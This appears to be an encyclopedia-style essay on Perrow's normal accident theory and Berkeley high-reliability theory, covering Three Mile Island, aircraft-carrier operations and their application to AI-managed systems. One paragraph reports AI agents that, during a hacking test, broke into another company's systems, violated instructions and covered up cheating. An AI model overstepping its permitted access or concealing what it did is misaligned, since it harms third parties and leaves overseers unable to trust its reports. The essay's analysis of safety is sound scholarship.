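# Normal Accident Theory and High-Reliability Theory Applied to AI-Managed Systems

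## The two theories and the question they raise about AI

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are two accounts of why organizations that run dangerous technologies have serious accidents or avoid them. Both emerged from American social science in the 1980s and developed around technologies such as nuclear power stations, aircraft and electricity grids. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who founded normal accident theory, held that some systems will eventually have accidents that no operator could have prevented, because their parts affect one another in hidden ways and leave no time to intervene. High-reliability theory began with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organizations that had run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. They concluded that suitable organization, training and culture can keep such accidents very rare. Since 2018,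 several researchers have applied this debate to artificial intelligence, as companies and public bodies let software make operating decisions that people used to make.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost its cooling, and over half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident asked Perrow to contribute, although, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents. Investigators at the time routinely blamed either the machine or the operator. After reading the reports, Perrow concluded that the accident had a more fundamental cause than either.

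Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching summary of Perrow's later book, lists four failures in the first thirteen seconds of the accident. The pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves closed for maintenance two days earlier and never reopened. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control-room light that seemed to show this valve was closed showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators could have handled any one of these failures easily. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse.

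Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that accidents like the one at Three Mile Island arise from the characteristics of the system itself. The people present cannot understand these accidents as they happen, so they usually assume that something more familiar has gone wrong and act on that assumption. Perrow accepted that better training, equipment and backup systems all help, but argued that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and told readers to expect about sixteen more in the next five years.

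Perrow found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and he set out to supply one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which covers fields from nuclear power to shipping and DNA research. The theory rests on two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hidden or not immediately understandable. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that a disturbance in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. Perrow calls accidents "normal" in systems that have a great deal of both, a term many people at first misread as "frequent". He explained it by saying, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (quoted in the Ohio University summary).

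In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow concludes from the theory that society should abandon some systems with great potential for catastrophe, cut others back sharply, or redesign them so that their parts interact more simply and failures spread less easily. He does not list trying harder to prevent accidents among these options.

### The Berkeley studies

The Berkeley project started in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Its founders did not begin by denying what Perrow had said. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, granted that the idea of normal accidents appeared well grounded in both experience and theory. They then pointed to a small group of American organizations that seemed to be exceptions, and named the ones they were studying: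 air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's aircraft carriers, and the grid management of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. (In her later history of the project, Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, gives the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case.)

The carriers surprised the researchers most. Utilities and air traffic controllers rely on careful selection, long training and stable teams, but a carrier's crew is young and largely inexperienced, and almost all of them leave within about forty months. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that anyone in the Navy was familiar with every task involved in flying aircraft from the ship, yet the flying still went well. The researchers looked for the explanation in constant retraining, in several people checking the same thing, and in the right of even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck to stop operations,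 because the expertise of a few outstanding individuals could not account for it. Later authors condensed findings like these into five practices.

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous, complex technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, though there is some dispute about how few. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes and criticizes a test Roberts once proposed, under which an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Roberts admits that researchers have never agreed on a definition and that most studies still begin by picking organizations the researchers already believe to be reliable. Such studies can show what reliable organizations do, but they are weaker evidence that these practices made the organizations reliable, since a less fortunate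 organization might have done the same.

### Accidents, slack and redundancy

Perrow gives "incident" and "accident" narrow meanings, based on four levels of a system. In a plant, for example, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, the cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the whole plant is the system. An incident is damage that stays within a part or a unit, and most failures are of this kind. An accident is damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system and interrupts what the system produces.

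Accidents come in two kinds. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to harm through a sequence that somebody had anticipated, such as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and operators could not understand in time. The size of the disaster does not determine which kind it is. *Accidents, Normal* excludes the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from system accidents because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Component failure accidents are far more common, even in the types of system that worried Perrow most.

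How an accident is labelled can have financial consequences. After Three Mile Island, the reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, maintained that one valve had failed and that the operators had then neglected to follow procedure. Perrow observed that owners like this kind of explanation because it implies that they can fix the fault and keep operating, whereas his own explanation implied that other plants had the same problem.

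Slack means spare time, stock, capacity or alternative methods that can absorb a disturbance. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas two rival designs allowed about fifteen and thirty minutes respectively. Those extra minutes are slack that an operator can use to think. Redundancy means having a second way to do a job in case the first fails. The backup can be a machine or a person. Roberts reports that on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, a second crew member watches what the first one does.

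Redundancy protects a system only if the backups do not fail together. Three Mile Island had more than one emergency pump, but all of them were useless because each was pushing water against a closed valve. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

### How much the AI does

This vocabulary applies whether or not the operator is a person, but it matters how much of the operating the AI takes over, which can vary.

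At the lowest degree, the AI advises. British police forces use live facial recognition in this way. Software compares the faces in a crowd with a watchlist and raises an alarm, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone. The officer's judgement matters because the alarms can be false. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites South Wales Police figures for fifteen early deployments, which led to 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms were wrong. The figures are old, but the software and officers still divide the work in the same way.

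At the next level, the AI acts with a person's approval. Programming assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code can work this way, proposing a change to a file or a command to run and waiting until the programmer allows it. These assistants are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems.

At the highest degree, the AI acts alone. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The company's remote staff can guide a car when its software requests help deciding how to proceed, but they do not steer or brake.

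An AI-managed system is a technical or organizational system in which AI makes operating decisions and carries them out, with people supervising or in reserve. The taxis fit this definition, but police facial recognition does not. A programming agent can come to fit it within an afternoon if its user tires of reading each request and grants permission in advance. Circumstances can also bring a system designed to give advice close to making decisions. Dietterich considers a proposal to add facial recognition to American police officers' body cameras, and imagines an officer confronting someone believed to be armed. That officer has no time to check an alarm.

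Besides the degree of delegation, it matters whether an AI system extends what people can do or merely replaces them. Ansell, writing as director of the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, suggests asking this question in *The AI Two-Step* as one way to work out how the AI will affect safety and reliability. The answer affects who will still know how to run the system when the AI fails.

### Would a very capable AI still have accidents?

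Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant better than any human crew. It does not tire, has every manual available, and reads every instrument at once. One might well expect it never to cause a disaster by accident, and conclude that the only remaining danger lies in its goals.

Perrow's theory offers little reassurance here, because it does not treat operator skill as the deciding factor. The operators at Three Mile Island did what some of the industry's experts had recommended, and Babcock and Wilcox's specialists on the site also found the event mysterious. But Perrow's argument combines two claims that may not hold equally well when the operator is a machine. The first is that people cannot comprehend a system accident while it is unfolding. This is partly a claim about human attention and memory under pressure, and a capable AI might overcome those limits. The second is that nobody can anticipate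 every way in which the parts of a complex system may interact. This is a claim about the system, and it would apply to a very intelligent operator too, though perhaps less often. How far the theory applies to AI operators depends on which claim it relies on more.

The Berkeley researchers thought that skill mattered a great deal, and that skill organized in the right way was nearly enough for safe operation. But the skill they found on the carriers belonged to the crew as a whole and survived the departure of almost everyone in it, so a brilliant operator in a badly run organization would not have impressed them. Under either theory, then, judging an AI-managed system requires knowing not only how capable the AI is, but also whether AI management makes the system easier to understand, whether it adds slack or uses it up, and whether AI systems can keep an organization running as reliably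 as those crews kept their ships.

This discussion concerns accidents, meaning harm that neither the people in charge nor the AI intended. If an AI set out to wreck a plant, that would be sabotage, and a theory of accidents would be the wrong way to analyse it. The distinction is not always clear. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who disclaim expert knowledge of computer science see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but note that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. The break-in is hard to classify as either an accident or sabotage because it was a deliberate step towards some other goal.

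### Who has applied the theories to AI

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, sided with Perrow in a 2018 conference paper, *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*. He argued that AI applications are prone to normal accidents and drew lessons for regulators. In the same year Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, compared Perrow's work with the Berkeley studies and leaned toward the latter, writing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization. His note is a few pages long and reports no experiment.

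In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) went further than either. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and that, as these systems spread, different algorithms will interact directly and so become tightly coupled. They conclude that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time. That conclusion depends on a forecast of how firms will connect their software, and firms could choose to connect it differently.

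Three Mile Island, the accident that started the dispute, returned to public argument in the autumn of 2026. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an L.A. Times contributor urged AI companies to copy what the nuclear industry did after the accident, when it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and had experts from each firm inspect the others. This remedy is close to the Berkeley researchers' approach. The contributor credits it with nearly five decades of improving safety, though he sits on the institute's advisory board and is hardly neutral. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the same model and attributes the 1979 accident to badly designed instruments and alarms and inadequate training. Perrow had heard that diagnosis within two years of the accident. He called the repairs that followed from it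 useful but minor, because they did not address the way the failures combined, which he thought had caused the accident.

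## How complexity and tight coupling produce accidents

Perrow uses a missed job interview to show how small failures combine. On the morning of the interview, a coffee pot cracks, and the applicant, now late, locks the car keys indoors. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but the applicant misses the interview because all the backups are unavailable on the same morning. Until then, nobody would have thought of a coffee pot and a bus strike as connected.

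Industrial systems have the same weakness on a larger scale. The updated edition of *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) lists six things that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. Engineers expect all of them to fail sometimes, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, and a single failure usually does little harm. The danger comes when failures interact. Interactive complexity makes this more likely and harder to see when it happens, and tight coupling then spreads the damage. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage, because people have time to work out what is wrong if it is complex but loosely coupled, and they at least know what is happening and could have prepared for it if it is simple but tightly coupled.

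### The marks of interactive complexity

Perrow calls most interactions in any system linear, meaning that they follow the expected sequence or are easy to see even if unplanned. For example, a crane operator who sees the hook fail above a boiler knows what will happen next. Complex interactions include those that nobody intended and those that someone intended but everyone has since forgotten. Ohio University estimates that perhaps 99 percent of interactions are linear in a safe system, compared with 90 percent in a vulnerable one. Complexity depends less on the number of parts than one might expect. Perrow classifies fighter aircraft production as linear and a university as complex.

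Perrow lists features that help identify systems in which complex interactions are likely. One is the proximity of parts that have no role in each other's work. In an accident he describes, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi near New Orleans. The wreck cut the hull just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, then leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine. The crew had felt only a slight jar, and when they found the fire they turned water hoses on it, which spread the oil.

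A common-mode connection is a shared dependence that can lead to common-cause failure. According to Ohio University, an operator at the Rancho Seco nuclear plant in California dropped a light bulb while changing it in a control panel in 1978. This caused a short circuit that disabled some of the sensors and controls, and the crew could not tell what condition the reactor was in after it shut itself down.

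When subsystems are interconnected, an ordinary action in one can have unexpected effects in another. Service workers at another reactor opened a tap to get purified water for cleaning and released radioactive gas, because nobody had yet set the valves behind the tap for that use. Feedback loops carry the effects of one step back to an earlier one. For example, a chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier stage, but a problem at the late stage can then change the temperature at the earlier one.

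Controls interact when using one changes what another will do. At the Dresden 2 plant outside Chicago, a stuck indicator made operators think coolant was low, so they overfilled the reactor with water, some of which got into the steam lines. When they then briefly opened a relief valve and closed it, a shock wave ran through the pipes and forced open several safety valves, which stayed open.

Operators often cannot observe what they need to know and have to infer it. Perrow calls this indirect information. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, kept its lines to other command posts open with a constant test message, formatted like a real attack warning but with the number of missiles set to zero. Perrow reports that a faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters knew what it had instructed the equipment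 to send but had no screen that showed what the equipment was sending.

Limited understanding is common in industries that transform materials, where engineers may know that a process works without knowing quite why. The start-up procedure at one chemical plant was based on the assumption that a change in fuel-gas pressure would always change the outlet temperature. After a catastrophic failure, an engineer at the plant explained that this was untrue over part of the range, so an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the pressure.

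The list in *Accidents, Normal* has one more entry, limited substitutions, which overlaps with the marks of tight coupling.

### The marks of tight coupling

A tightly coupled process cannot be delayed. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat for days after its chain reaction stops, and it must be cooled throughout. The steps must also happen in a fixed order. Ohio University illustrates this with a degree. Students must take the introductory courses in their major before the advanced ones, but they can take the general requirements in almost any order, so the major is the tightly coupled part. Often only one method will reach the goal. The operators of a hydroelectric dam have far fewer ways to do their job than a car maker, which can change a material or hire a contractor to build a part.

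The tanker Torrey Canyon was wrecked while running on a schedule with little slack. In Perrow's account, the captain had to catch high water at a Welsh port or wait five days for the next suitable tide. His ship lay so deep that he also needed about four hours in calm water to move oil between tanks and raise the hull by two inches. To save six hours, he took a passage through the Scilly Islands. There he met fishing boats, turned too late, and found that he had left the steering on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow observes that the captain's choice itself tightened the system, because it brought the ship closer to the rocks and left him no spare time. Commercial pressure can therefore make a system more tightly coupled even when no one changes the equipment.

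In tightly coupled systems, buffers and substitutes exist only where designers have put them. DuPont built its nineteenth-century gunpowder mills with flimsy walls facing the river, so that the frequent explosions would blow out over the water and spare the neighbouring sheds. In looser systems, people can often improvise what the designers forgot. Improvisation is possible in a nuclear plant, but it depends on luck. During the recovery at Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool a core. One failed quickly, and the other lasted for days.

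### Three Mile Island, step by step

The Three Mile Island plant had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and picked up heat. The steam generators transferred that heat to the secondary loop, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. The primary loop was connected to a tank called the pressurizer, which was normally half water and half steam. The steam in the tank absorbed shocks and let the operators control the pressure.

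When subsystems are interconnected, routine work on one can disable another. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance crew had been using air and water to clear a blocked pipe in the machines that purify the secondary water, according to the presidential commission's account in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Some water probably leaked into the air system that worked those machines' valves. The valves closed, and at 36 seconds past four in the morning the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, which cut off the plant's main means of removing heat.

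The emergency pumps started at once, but a closed valve on each of the two lines blocked the water. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Both lines had failed together through a common-mode connection, and the steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. An operator restored the water after eight minutes, and the commission concluded that its loss had no significant effect on the outcome. The loss mainly confused the crew while a more serious problem was under way.

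Without cooling from the secondary loop, pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, and nobody could pause it to think. Thirteen seconds in, the relief valve should have closed but stuck open, and the crew trusted a panel light that seemed to show it shut but gave only indirect information about the valve.

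Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered two large pumps, which began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had no gauge for the water above the core. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. They relied on the pressurizer level instead and assumed that if the pressurizer held enough water, the core did too.

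On that assumption, the plant was taking in too much water. If the pressurizer filled completely, which operators call "going solid", it would lose its cushion of steam, pressure would be harder to control, and pipes might break. Instructors had taught the operators to prevent this. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps started, they shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

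Soon afterwards the water in the core began to boil. Steam takes up more room than water, so it pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, where the level rose still further. The operators took this as confirmation that the system had too much water, and they began to drain some off. This created a feedback loop, because the system looked fuller as it lost more water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* estimates that after the operators' changes, about 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and over 100 more through the drain line, while only 50 were going in. That rate cannot have lasted, because the commission put the total loss over the first 100 minutes at about 32,000 gallons, which was over a third of the coolant.

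Cutting the injection was the most serious error of the morning, but people with more time and knowledge than the crew made the same judgement. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same in a similar accident in 1977, and escaped damage partly because their reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity. Perrow found that some specialists at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, also feared going solid more than a shortage of water. One member of the presidential commission remarked that a crew has to decide whether to cut back before it can know that doing so would be wrong, and the manufacturer's engineer agreed.

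The pipe below the relief valve was also hot, and one emergency procedure listed 200 degrees Fahrenheit as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking for some time, so the pipe was often nearly that hot on an ordinary day. The shift supervisor remembered a reading of about 230 and took it for leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285, but the computer's printout was running far behind. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

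The crew's limited understanding also mattered. None of them had seen low pressure and a high pressurizer level together, in the plant or in training. The National Academies stated that the operators did not really understand what went on in a reactor. The commission thought the crew should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature that they were losing coolant. Later critics have likewise blamed training and management more than the system.

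Shortly after five o'clock, the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were now moving steam as well as water. The operators again followed their training and switched the pumps off to protect them, two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. But this endangered the core, which now had no forced flow of water. The conflict is an example of multiple interacting controls, which Perrow lists as a mark of complex systems.

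At 6:22 somebody finally closed a backup valve below the one that had stuck. The idea may have come from the manufacturer's representative, who asked about the valve by phone, or from a supervisor arriving for the next shift. One operator also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. According to the NRC, the small amount of radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

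### The chart

Perrow charted industries by their interactions, from linear to complex, and by their coupling. The chart's four cells contain the following examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways, continuous production of drugs or bread | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, DNA research, military early warning |
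| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms, welfare agencies |

A dam can fail catastrophically, and once it starts to give way, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. On an assembly line, people can both see the fault and stop the line. A university has many unexpected interactions, which *Accidents, Normal* says universities value, and these rarely do harm because another teacher can take a class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. The top right cell is the only one where people face a failure they can neither understand nor pause, and Perrow expects system accidents there.

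The chart's axes have no units, and Perrow placed systems on it by judgement. Some placements are close calls, such as mining, which he put only slightly on the complex side because gas can move unpredictably through shafts and tunnels. Two of the organizations that the Berkeley researchers first studied, air traffic control and a power grid, fall in the linear half of the chart, so their good records are weaker evidence against his theory than they first appear.

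A system's position on Perrow's chart can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when technology allowed controllers to keep aircraft further apart in narrow lanes. Jet engines have simpler interactions than the piston engines they replaced. Perrow later named software failures among the new candidates for the list of risky systems, though he drew the chart long before anyone needed to place AI on it.

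### Why skill does not rescue the operator

Perrow did not include operator skill on either axis because he thought that even good operators fail in a system accident, for reasons that more training will not remove.

Training prepares people for failures that someone has already imagined. In 1979, the nuclear industry trained its operators on what it called design-based accidents, which generally had one main cause and a planned response. Perrow points out that nearly all reactor accidents had involved several failures, and that trainers did not simulate these because the number of combinations was almost limitless. Workers at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that one or two would usually be in the wrong position for no good reason. A thousand valves can form about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations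 are harmless, but nobody can rehearse enough of them to find the dangerous ones.

In 1977 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, foresaw much of the accident when he described how operators might see the pressurizer filling and wrongly cut the injection. His report reached the NRC that year and Babcock and Wilcox eleven months before the accident. Babcock and Wilcox's own engineers, alarmed by Davis-Besse, spent over a year trying to have a similar warning sent to every plant with that equipment, but the company had still not sent it when the accident happened. These warnings make it hard to argue that nobody could have anticipated the accident. Perrow replied that such a warning stands out only afterwards. The NRC received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and an operator would have had to remember the right one for years, recognize which kind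 of accident was under way, and then recall the report at once.

Recognizing the problem is harder. People choose an explanation early, almost without noticing, and then judge each new reading by whether it fits. "Each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about," one supervisor told investigators. If the first few results are consistent with the explanation, people forget that it was a guess, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious or look like instrument faults. Some of the instruments at Three Mile Island really were faulty, so doubting them was often sensible. The crew could have tested its explanation if it had had a day to spare, but it had to act within minutes, and its actions changed the readings.

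Better instructions do not necessarily solve the problem. After the accident, experts told operators to keep the injection running in such cases. Perrow reports that several months later, staff at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and the experts largely returned to the old ones. An engineer at the chemical plant with the misleading start-up procedure wrote that if a plant needs "superhuman operators" to stay within safe limits, the plant needs modification.

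### The authority dilemma

Complexity and tight coupling also make conflicting demands on an organization. Complexity calls for decentralized authority because when failures interact in unexpected ways, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of noticing and understanding them. They need freedom to investigate, depart from the manual and act without asking. Tight coupling calls for centralized authority because a disturbance spreads quickly, one operator's action affects everyone else's work, and only people at the top can see the whole system. Those at the top must decide the response in advance, and operators must carry it out immediately.

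In three cells of the chart, an organization can choose a form of control that suits it. A dam can have central command, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and a post office can manage either way. A nuclear plant needs central command and local discretion at the same time. Perrow returned to this problem repeatedly and concluded that "we could not find a way to have both". Operators who always obey the manual will follow it into an accident it does not cover, but those who feel free to ignore it will sometimes misdiagnose a problem and undo the response that would have saved the plant.

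According to *Accidents, Normal*, organizations that run risky systems usually err towards central control, because designers and managers prefer it. Central control went furthest in the early American space programme, where designers planned the flight, controllers on the ground ran it, and the astronaut had almost nothing to do. In chemical plants, by contrast, operators sometimes override the central automatic system and shut down sections by hand. Perrow also worried that a society that insists on keeping very dangerous systems might accept authoritarian organizations as a way to make them safer.

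The argument is strong if authority must stay with either headquarters or the operators, but weaker if an organization can shift it between them as conditions change. The Berkeley researchers believed they had seen organizations do this.

### Why safety devices can disappoint

The usual response to an accident is to add a safeguard. Perrow had two objections to relying on this.

Safeguards can cause accidents, partly because each one is another part that can fail and affect the parts around it. The Fermi reactor near Detroit was damaged in this way. According to Ohio University, an official safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet to the reactor, which did not appear on the blueprints. The coolant tore one loose, and it blocked the coolant's path until some of the fuel melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, but it began with a safety device.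 In another case, a short in a testing circuit drained the power of one of the Ranger spacecraft before it reached the moon. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal Nuclear Safety, argued that engineers often cause common-mode failures by adding complexity, much of it meant to prevent such failures.

The same difficulty arose at Three Mile Island. A Babcock and Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend the seemingly obvious remedy, a gauge for the water above the core, because he thought it would make other problems worse. The plant also had a backup system for returning contaminated liquid to the reactor building, but staff did not dare use it because it might leak, so they vented radioactive gas instead.

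Perrow's other objection is that people often use the added safety to pursue other goals. The relief valve at Three Mile Island protected the reactor from high pressure, but it also let the reactor keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the company expensive shutdowns. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. In Perrow's skiing example, better equipment and smoother slopes made the sport safer for each skier, so resorts advertised for beginners, who fell more often and ran into the experts. Perrow also once believed that air traffic controllers put safety first, but he later accepted the writer William Langewiesche's view that they mainly aimed to fit as many aircraft as possible into the available landing slots, with safety as a limit they had to respect.

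These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident or encourage riskier operation, but judging whether safeguards do more harm than good overall would also require counting the accidents they prevented. Perrow acknowledged that civil aviation, which has many safeguards, had reduced its accident rate until flying was safer than staying at home.

### What to abandon, restrict or tolerate

If some accidents are inevitable, people can still decide which systems are worth having. Perrow drew a second chart to help with this decision. One axis measures how great a catastrophe a system could cause through both system accidents and component failures. The other measures how much it would cost to do without the system. Ohio University describes the three resulting groups.

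Perrow would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because they could cause the worst catastrophes and he considered the alternatives cheap. In 1981 nuclear plants produced about 12 percent of American electricity, and by Perrow's count the country's other power stations had more than twice that much spare capacity. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, whose benefits are harder to replace. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

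Whether a system has a catastrophe depends on more than its position on the complexity chart. Chemical plants are in the same cell as nuclear plants, yet Perrow was willing to keep them. The leak at Bhopal in December 1984, the year his book appeared, killed thousands of people and led him to ask why there had been only one Bhopal when hundreds of plants had the same potential. He concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that a catastrophe needs its own unlucky combination of conditions, such as a large release, wind in the wrong direction and a crowd nearby that has had no warning. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly but lacked the other conditions.

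Perrow also recommended measures short of closing dangerous plants. Governments could move them away from cities and make their owners pay the full cost of accidents. Companies could run smaller operations, though these would be less efficient, and separate hazards that don't need to be kept together. He saw no engineering reason, for example, to store spent nuclear fuel in pools on top of the power plant. He accepted that nuclear plants might become highly reliable in time, because almost every system that started out both complex and tightly coupled had later become less so.

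## How high-reliability organizations keep accidents rare

The Berkeley researchers believed that some organizations had escaped Perrow's authority dilemma, and their most detailed evidence came from the flight decks of aircraft carriers.

### Choosing and watching the cases

The project grew out of a run of disasters that seemed to have organizational causes, including the Bhopal leak and the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City. The researchers looked for organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not, which led them to the carriers, air traffic control, and Pacific Gas and Electric's grid and nuclear plant. Personal connections helped them get access. La Porte had been a Marine Corps pilot, and according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, he managed to get the team placements on two carriers. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the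 USS Carl Vinson for people from all three organizations, and Roberts recalls that their managers felt they faced the same challenges.

The organizations studied as high-reliability differed in how they operated and what they counted as success. Air traffic controllers stay far from danger by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, and few controllers leave in an ordinary year. An aircraft carrier's crew works much closer to the limits of its equipment, and its members change constantly. Roberts describes later work by Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, who point out that a nuclear operator must prevent any release of radiation, while a grid operator accepts some power cuts and concentrates on restoring supply.

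The researchers followed the aircraft carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They mostly watched, because they thought formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use until they knew what to ask.

Besides the choice of successful cases, Roberts acknowledges two other limitations of this method. The team studied only parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations on a ship that also has to navigate, store weapons and feed six thousand people, and the whole can be unreliable even when one part is reliable. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, later had a gas pipeline explode at San Bruno, which Roberts lists among notable failures of reliability. The researchers also knew little about how each practice had begun, so they could not always tell which ones still mattered. She illustrates this with a story,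 probably invented, about an artillery crew before the Second World War in which one man stood to the side with his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew that he was going through the motions of holding the horses until a veteran of the previous war explained it.

Much of what the carrier crews knew was not written down. Rochlin and colleagues found that manuals described single tasks in detail and warned against past mistakes, but did not explain how to run the whole ship smoothly. Even carriers of the same class differed, so each crew had to learn its own ship. The Navy had tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson. It could work as intended only if somebody knew and entered almost every detail of the ship's operations, which the researchers thought was close to impossible.

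### One landing, step by step

Work on a landing starts the day before, when officers from many units plan the flights. Each officer resists demands that would endanger his own unit and asks as much as he can of the others. They settle most disagreements by arguing in person or over the phone, and a superior gives a direct order only when they cannot agree.

A carrier pilot lands by using a hook on the aircraft's tail to catch a cable stretched across the deck. Four machines below deck, called arresting engines, control how hard the cables pull, and the crew must set them for the speed and weight of each incoming aircraft. If an engine is set for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it is set for too light an aircraft, the plane may roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

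Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, so one team's mistake does not spread to the others. Only a mistake in the control tower could make all four settings wrong for the same reason, and the Navy has added further independent checks there. This arrangement protects the ship against a common-cause failure like the one that disabled the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island.

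Meanwhile, people at several stations talk constantly over different channels. The crew repeats the engine settings in the tower and at the landing signal officer's station on the flight deck. As many as a dozen people elsewhere in the ship may be listening. At first the researchers heard only chatter. They later realized that experienced sailors were listening for departures from the routine rather than following every word, and reacted almost instantly when they heard one. Sailors can do this because many have learned one another's jobs.

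A junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck has a duty to suspend flight operations himself, because events move too fast for him to ask permission. His superiors may later criticize his judgement, but they will not punish him for being wrong, and they often praise him publicly if he was right. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. His report grounded every aircraft, and he received a commendation for making it.

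After landing, each aircraft must be out of the way before the next one arrives. Deck crews plan these movements on a model of the deck. One of the researchers tried it and jammed the model so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear the deck.

In routine periods, rank determines who makes decisions. When the pace rises or an emergency begins, whoever knows most about the problem decides, and senior officers watch and intervene only if they see something about to go wrong. La Porte and Paula Consolini described this shift in a 1991 paper that became one of the project's best-known works. A senior officer suggested that the researchers think of several organizations laid over the formal one, each taking effect at different times. Many officers changed roles numerous times a day. Formal rank made this easier, because everyone knew where they stood and had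 less reason to compete.

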